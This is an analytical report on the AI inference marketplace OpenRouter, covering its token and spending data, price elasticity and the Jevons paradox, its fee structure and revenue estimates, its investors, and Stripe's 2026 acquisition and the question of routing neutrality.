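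The Grid's *Basket Unit Cost* (2026) estimates spending from the public token counts and list prices of the 50 leading models. On 22 October, its figures were $32 million and 28.1 trillion tokens, or about $1.14 per million tokens. Weighted by spending, the average list price was $5.11 per million, because expensive models accounted for a larger share of spending than of tokens. The estimate ignores cache discounts, so actual spending must have been well below $32 million.

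AI companies often argue that price cuts pay for themselves because customers then use much more. This is a version of the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Whether the argument holds depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly use rises as the price falls. If elasticity is above 1, a lower price increases total spending, and if it is exactly 1, spending stays the same.

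EconoTimes reports that OpenRouter's measure was 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth up to 16 November. In the latest four weeks, paid tokens rose 39% while spending didn't grow, which implies an elasticity of about 1. Kedrosky (2026) links to an OpenRouter post about whether the Jevons paradox is holding and writes in *Chart of the Day* that spending is flatlining and elasticity is falling ever closer to zero. He is right about spending, but an elasticity near zero doesn't fit these figures. At zero, token use wouldn't have risen and spending would have fallen with the price.

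The measure is also a poor way to estimate the effect of a price cut. New customers and more active agents would have increased use even at constant prices, and the average price fell partly because customers chose cheaper models. Fradkin noted in 2025 that a proper test would require a change in the price of a single model. OpenAI created such a test when it discounted two models, Terra and Luna, from 27 July to 14 August 2026 and left a third, Sol, at list price. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, compared with 1.1-fold for Sol.

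That is a huge response, but most of the market share OpenAI gained came from other companies' models. Customers who can switch so easily will move to whichever model is discounted. If every company offered the same discount at once, total use would probably increase by much less.

### How far the figures apply to AI use elsewhere

OpenRouter's token counts measure what people ran, so they are better evidence than surveys of what people intend to buy. But they leave out applications that AI companies run themselves, such as ChatGPT, where most of the public uses AI. They also leave out developers who buy directly from a model author. Fradkin notes that Cursor, a popular coding tool, either did not use OpenRouter or did not disclose it, and that coding and role-play were overrepresented. The counts probably also understate OpenAI's share, since a developer who wants only OpenAI's models has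 little need of a marketplace.

YipitData describes OpenRouter's users as likely to be price-sensitive and found that they moved to cheaper models far more rapidly than other groups of customers. Large enterprises, few of which use OpenRouter, have contracts and security reviews that slow such changes. Open-weight models have a 69% share on OpenRouter but could therefore have a much smaller share of corporate use. Geographic balance doesn't correct for this difference in customers, though SaaStr argues that the data are a fair proxy for global trends because half the volume comes from the United States and half from elsewhere.

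The same problem affects the best evidence that customers want more than one model. Fradkin found that all four large applications he examined used a mix of models. Cline and Roo Code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet most and Gemini 2.5 Pro second, even though Claude cost more and scored lower on a coding benchmark (60.4% against 72.9%). SillyTavern's users favoured DeepSeek and Claude, and Shapes Inc mostly used Gemini 2.0 Flash and a small Llama model. This is good evidence that no single model suited everyone, but Fradkin could see only each application's total, so a mix could come from individual users switching between models or from different users each sticking to one.

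OpenRouter's data will tend to exaggerate how much developers in general switch models, because the customers who stay are disproportionately those who value switching. A company that settles on one model and runs up a large bill can save OpenRouter's fee by opening an account with the provider.

The token counts are more useful for spotting changes early, since OpenRouter's customers can try a new model within hours of its release. The rise of agents on OpenRouter between 2025 and 2026 is too large to be a quirk of measurement, but their 76% share of tokens may not hold elsewhere. The totals also can't be converted into demand for chips because, as EconoTimes points out, different models can need very different amounts of hardware for the same number of tokens.

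Clark estimated in 2026 that OpenRouter's 28 trillion tokens a week were roughly 1% of global inference. Checking that would require token counts from every large AI company and cloud provider, including usage in their own products, and much of that data is private. OpenRouter's volume was about six times higher by October, so its share would still be 1% only if everyone else's volume had grown just as fast.

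## Fees, investors and the sale to Stripe

OpenRouter earns most of its money from a fee on credit purchases. It adds nothing to the providers' prices, so a request costs the same as it would directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, as PYMNTS's *Stripe Doubles Down on AI With OpenRouter Deal* explains. A customer who wants $1,000 of credit on the Standard plan pays $1,055. OpenRouter passes the $1,000 to providers as the customer's requests use it, and keeps the $55 as its platform fee.

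OpenRouter has charged a 5.5% fee on credit purchases, with a minimum of 80 cents, since June 2025, though press reports often give the fee as 5%. OpenRouter's *Simplifying Our Platform Fee* (2025) compares the old and new charges at several order sizes, and the old ones fit a formula of about 5.26% plus 35 cents. The change lowered the fee for orders between roughly $9 and $148 and raised it for all others. OpenRouter told customers that most of them would pay less, which may well be true, but the fee on $1,000 of credit rose from $52.98 to $55.

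According to OpenRouter's *Pricing*, there is now also a Business plan with an 8% fee, while Enterprise customers negotiate their own terms. For the extra 2.5%, Business customers mainly get a guarantee that they can keep requests inside the EU or the US. If no provider there can serve a request, it fails.

Customers can also bring their own API key from a provider, which then bills them directly. OpenRouter used to charge 5% on all such use. Then Vercel, a web application host, launched a competing service with no markup. Coplay's *OpenRouter drops fees in response to Vercel's AI Gateway* reports that OpenRouter made each customer's first million own-key requests free that October. The free allowance is now $25,000 of inference a month at list prices, with a 5% fee above that. A customer who uses $25,000 a month therefore pays OpenRouter nothing instead of $1,375, but one who uses $1 million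 still pays $48,750 instead of $55,000.

### Spending and revenue

In a June 2025 press release, OpenRouter (2025) said that its run rate for inference spending had grown from $10 million in October 2024 to over $100 million in May 2025. At a fee of about 5%, OpenRouter earns only about $5 million in revenue on $100 million of spending.

Help Net Security's *OpenRouter raises $40 million to simplify AI model overload* cites a Wall Street Journal report that customers spent about $8 million in May, ten times as much as in October. That is $96 million a year, slightly below the $100 million rate, but spending was rising so fast that it could easily have passed that rate by the last week of May. Fradkin's independent count of over $200,000 a day in April, or about $73 million a year, also fits.

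The later dollar figures come from journalists and outside analysts. Many are estimates from the research firm Sacra, which published Asplund's *OpenRouter at $100M GMV* (2025) and *3T+ token/day Coinbase of the inference economy* (2026). The July 2026 figure comes from The Information's *OpenRouter Financials Suggest Steep Price For Possible Acquirer Stripe*, which cites an unnamed person with knowledge of the company's finances.

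| Date | Annualized revenue | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $1 million | outside estimate | Asplund |
| May 2025 | $5 million | outside estimate | Asplund |
| October 2025 | $10 million | outside analysis | Marks |
| End of 2025 | $19 million | outside estimate | Asplund |
| March 2026 | $50 million | outside estimate | Asplund |
| July 2026 | $140 million | press report | The Information |
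| August 2026 | $160 million | outside estimate | Sacra's company profile |

At a 5.5% fee, $140 million of revenue means customers were spending about $2.5 billion a year, or $7 million a day. The Grid's list-price estimate of $32 million a day for October would imply annual revenue of over $600 million. The lower figure is more believable, though such a large gap is a reason to be careful with both.

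One of Sacra's explanations is hard to reconcile with its revenue figures. In *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026), Asplund writes that token volume had nearly tripled since March while revenue per token fell about 60%. Together, those changes would have raised revenue only about 20%, from $50 million to $60 million, not $140 million. The Information's source supports the $140 million figure, so the 60% is probably wrong or measured from an earlier date.

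Revenue may also have stopped growing since the summer. Paid spending rose 7.6-fold between early January and mid-November, according to OpenRouter's data. Multiplying Sacra's starting figure of $19 million by that growth gives about $144 million in November, hardly more than in July. Sacra's figure is an estimate and the spending data leave out some customers, so revenue could still be rising slowly. But it can't have kept growing at the 29% a month that Asplund reported for the spring and early summer.

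OpenRouter keeps a large share of its revenue because it doesn't run the models. PYMNTS's *Stripe’s OpenRouter Bid 70 Times Company’s Annual Revenue* cites a report by The Information that OpenRouter spent 28.5% of its revenue on serving customers. That left about $100 million a year for everything else.

### The investors

Andreessen Horowitz led a $12.5 million seed round in February 2025, and Menlo Ventures led a $28 million Series A that April. OpenRouter announced both rounds in June as a combined $40 million. A person familiar with the deal told the Wall Street Journal that the company was worth around $500 million. That valuation was about 100 times its annualized revenue.

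Casado, a partner at a16z, writes in *OpenRouter & Stripe* (2026) that the firm already knew Atallah because it had invested in OpenSea. He says OpenRouter's first selling point was pooling customers to get them better deals from model providers. He concedes that it wasn't obvious at the time that the company was building a durable business.

In May 2026 OpenRouter (2026) announced a $113 million Series B led by CapitalG, the growth fund of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The venture arms of Nvidia, ServiceNow, MongoDB, Snowflake and Databricks also took part. The Information's *Startup That Helps Developers Pick AI Models Nears $1.3 Billion Valuation* had reported the talks and put the valuation, including the new money, at $1.3 billion. That valuation was about 26 times OpenRouter's revenue and had risen much more slowly than revenue had.

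CapitalG expected companies to start treating inference as an ordinary operating cost in 2026. It predicted that finance departments would then want to control that cost, and that open-weight models a few months behind the best closed ones would give them a cheaper option. The shift towards cheap models came quickly, but it slowed growth in the spending that OpenRouter's fee depends on.

### The sale

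On 23 July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Stripe was in talks to buy OpenRouter for around $10 billion. At that price, Stripe would have paid about 70 times OpenRouter's annualized revenue, compared with the multiple of about 22 that SpaceX had paid for the coding tool Cursor.

Stripe and OpenRouter announced an agreement on 19 August without giving a price. Three days earlier, Sun, Mascarenhas and Smith (2026), in *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter*, had put it at more than $7 billion. Dina (2026), in *Stripe seals its OpenRouter deal for a reported $7.5bn or more*, compares two later reports, one of $7.5 billion from the New York Times and one of more than $8 billion, mostly in stock, from Axios. Stripe's shares don't trade on a public exchange, so people could agree on the number of shares and still disagree about the price in dollars. At $7.5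 billion, Stripe paid about 54 times OpenRouter's July revenue, and OpenRouter's value had risen almost sixfold in three months.

The New York Times also reported that $1.5 billion would go to the founders and $6 billion to investors. That split is odd because, at the reported valuations, Series A and Series B investors together bought only about 14% of the company. For investors to own 80%, seed investors would have had to buy roughly two thirds of the company for $12.5 million. The $6 billion probably includes money for other shareholders, such as employees, or the founders' $1.5 billion may be a separate payment on top of what they received for their shares.

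OpenRouter expected the sale to close within weeks, but it took twelve. Stripe announced on 10 November that the sale had closed, according to Stripe Japan's *Stripe、OpenRouter の買収を完了* (2026). The Stack's *Stripe acquires OpenRouter, setting up a battle for AI routing business* calls the purchase Stripe's largest acquisition.

Stripe already helped AI companies charge their customers. It had a product called Token Billing, and in January 2026 it had bought Metronome, whose software meters customers' usage and bills them for it. In its announcement, Stripe said adding OpenRouter would let it help businesses with both revenue and costs.

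In the completion announcement, Stripe Japan argues for bringing billing and the purchase of inference together, because companies often manage them separately and so can't see which tasks are profitable. Suppose a company charges its customers two cents for each email summary, collecting the money through Stripe and buying the tokens through OpenRouter. With both records in one place, it could see that summaries of very long emails cost three cents to produce, and move those to a cheaper model.

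Stripe also had a more self-interested reason for the deal. Axios' *What's behind Stripe's OpenRouter move* (2026) notes that payments companies depend on networks, and that OpenRouter could let Stripe see AI spending across many models.

On the day of the agreement, OpenRouter said it wanted access to Stripe's customers, data on how internet businesses grow, and experience running infrastructure. It also expected fraud and abuse to become harder for AI companies to deal with, and thought nobody handled them better than Stripe. That is a practical reason to sell for a company of 90 people that provides prepaid credit to millions of strangers. OpenRouter was already using several of Stripe's tools. According to Marks, Stripe was using LiteLLM, one of OpenRouter's competitors, as recently as April.

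### Can customers avoid the fee?

A developer who spends $100 a month on inference would save $5.50 by leaving OpenRouter, which isn't worth an afternoon's work. A company that spends $10 million a year would save up to $550,000, enough to pay engineers to build and maintain the connections. Marks considers this OpenRouter's central weakness, because its best customers have the most to gain by leaving and the means to do it. Model authors would also rather deal with large customers directly, and could offer them discounts or restrict what OpenRouter may sell.

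Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex both supply OpenRouter and compete with it. A company with a large Amazon contract can use many models through Bedrock without adding another vendor, and Amazon has a feature that routes prompts between models.

LiteLLM is a free, open-source program that companies run on their own servers. Netflix, Adobe and SAP use it, partly because it lets them write their own routing rules and keep data within their own systems. But customers have to run and secure it themselves. In March 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM and reportedly used it to steal terabytes of data from Mercor, one of its customers. Asplund expects the breach to push buyers towards managed services such as OpenRouter.

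OpenRouter also faces more managed competitors. Portkey was handling $500,000 of inference spend a day in February 2026, about a fifth of the daily spend implied by OpenRouter's estimated revenue for March. Merge launched a gateway that spring, and the expense-management company Ramp launched a router the same day Stripe announced its deal, as Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* (2026) notes.

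OpenRouter's reply is that connecting to many models reliably is harder than it looks. In the 2025 press release, Atallah said that companies were replacing gateways they had built themselves with OpenRouter, but he gave no numbers and had a commercial interest in the claim. Revenue is better evidence, since it grew more than sevenfold in the first seven months of 2026 even though OpenRouter kept its 5.5% fee and customers had free and cheaper alternatives.

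The fee therefore looks fairly safe among small and medium-sized customers. It is much weaker among the largest, and the free own-key allowance and negotiated Enterprise prices are signs that OpenRouter knows this. OpenRouter had only two salespeople for large accounts in April 2026, so it had hardly tested that market before the sale. Stripe may not need the full fee, since it could afford to charge less for routing if routing brings in customers for its billing products.

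### Can a router owned by Stripe stay neutral?

Stripe processes payments for most companies that develop AI, and it now also owns a service that helps customers choose between their models. Forrester describes this as sitting on both ends of the same transaction. A developer that brings Stripe a lot of payment business might ask for a better position in the Auto Router or the rankings. Stripe could also learn which models are gaining customers, for what kind of work and at what cost, which would be valuable to rival developers.

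OpenRouter's investors gave it conflicts of interest before Stripe bought it. Alphabet owns Google, which develops Gemini and sells models through Vertex, and Nvidia publishes its own models and sells chips to many providers. A minority stake doesn't give an investor control of routing, and nobody has produced evidence that these investors influenced it. The sale also weakened their connection to OpenRouter. If Axios is right that Stripe paid mostly in stock, they now own small stakes in Stripe, a much larger company.

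OpenRouter promised that its commitment to treating models equally "doesn't bend to any model, any provider, or any parent company", and that only users' interests would determine routing. Stripe has a commercial reason to keep that promise, since favouring one AI company would anger the others, which are also Stripe's customers.

The percentage fee creates a conflict of interest whoever owns OpenRouter, because the company earns more when customers choose expensive models. OpenRouter has handled this conflict well. Its new Auto Router cut the cost of the general-knowledge test by almost two thirds, which would reduce the fee from about $22 to $8 for a customer buying credit.

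The sale closed less than a month ago, so there is little evidence yet about Stripe's influence. The Standard fee is still 5.5%. The Business plan doesn't appear in the profile that Marks updated on 20 October, so it may be new, but it is optional. OpenRouter has kept publishing unflattering data, including the figures to 16 November that showed spending had stopped growing. A cheap model still led its rankings in early December, so Stripe is unlikely to be pushing customers towards expensive ones. However, most customers name the model themselves, and the rankings wouldn't show a small bias in the models chosen for the rest.

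Outsiders could test provider routing by sending a few thousand requests for one open-weight model, letting OpenRouter choose the provider, and comparing each provider's share of requests with the share expected under the published price-based rule. The Auto Router is much harder to check because it ranks models using spending data that only OpenRouter has in full.
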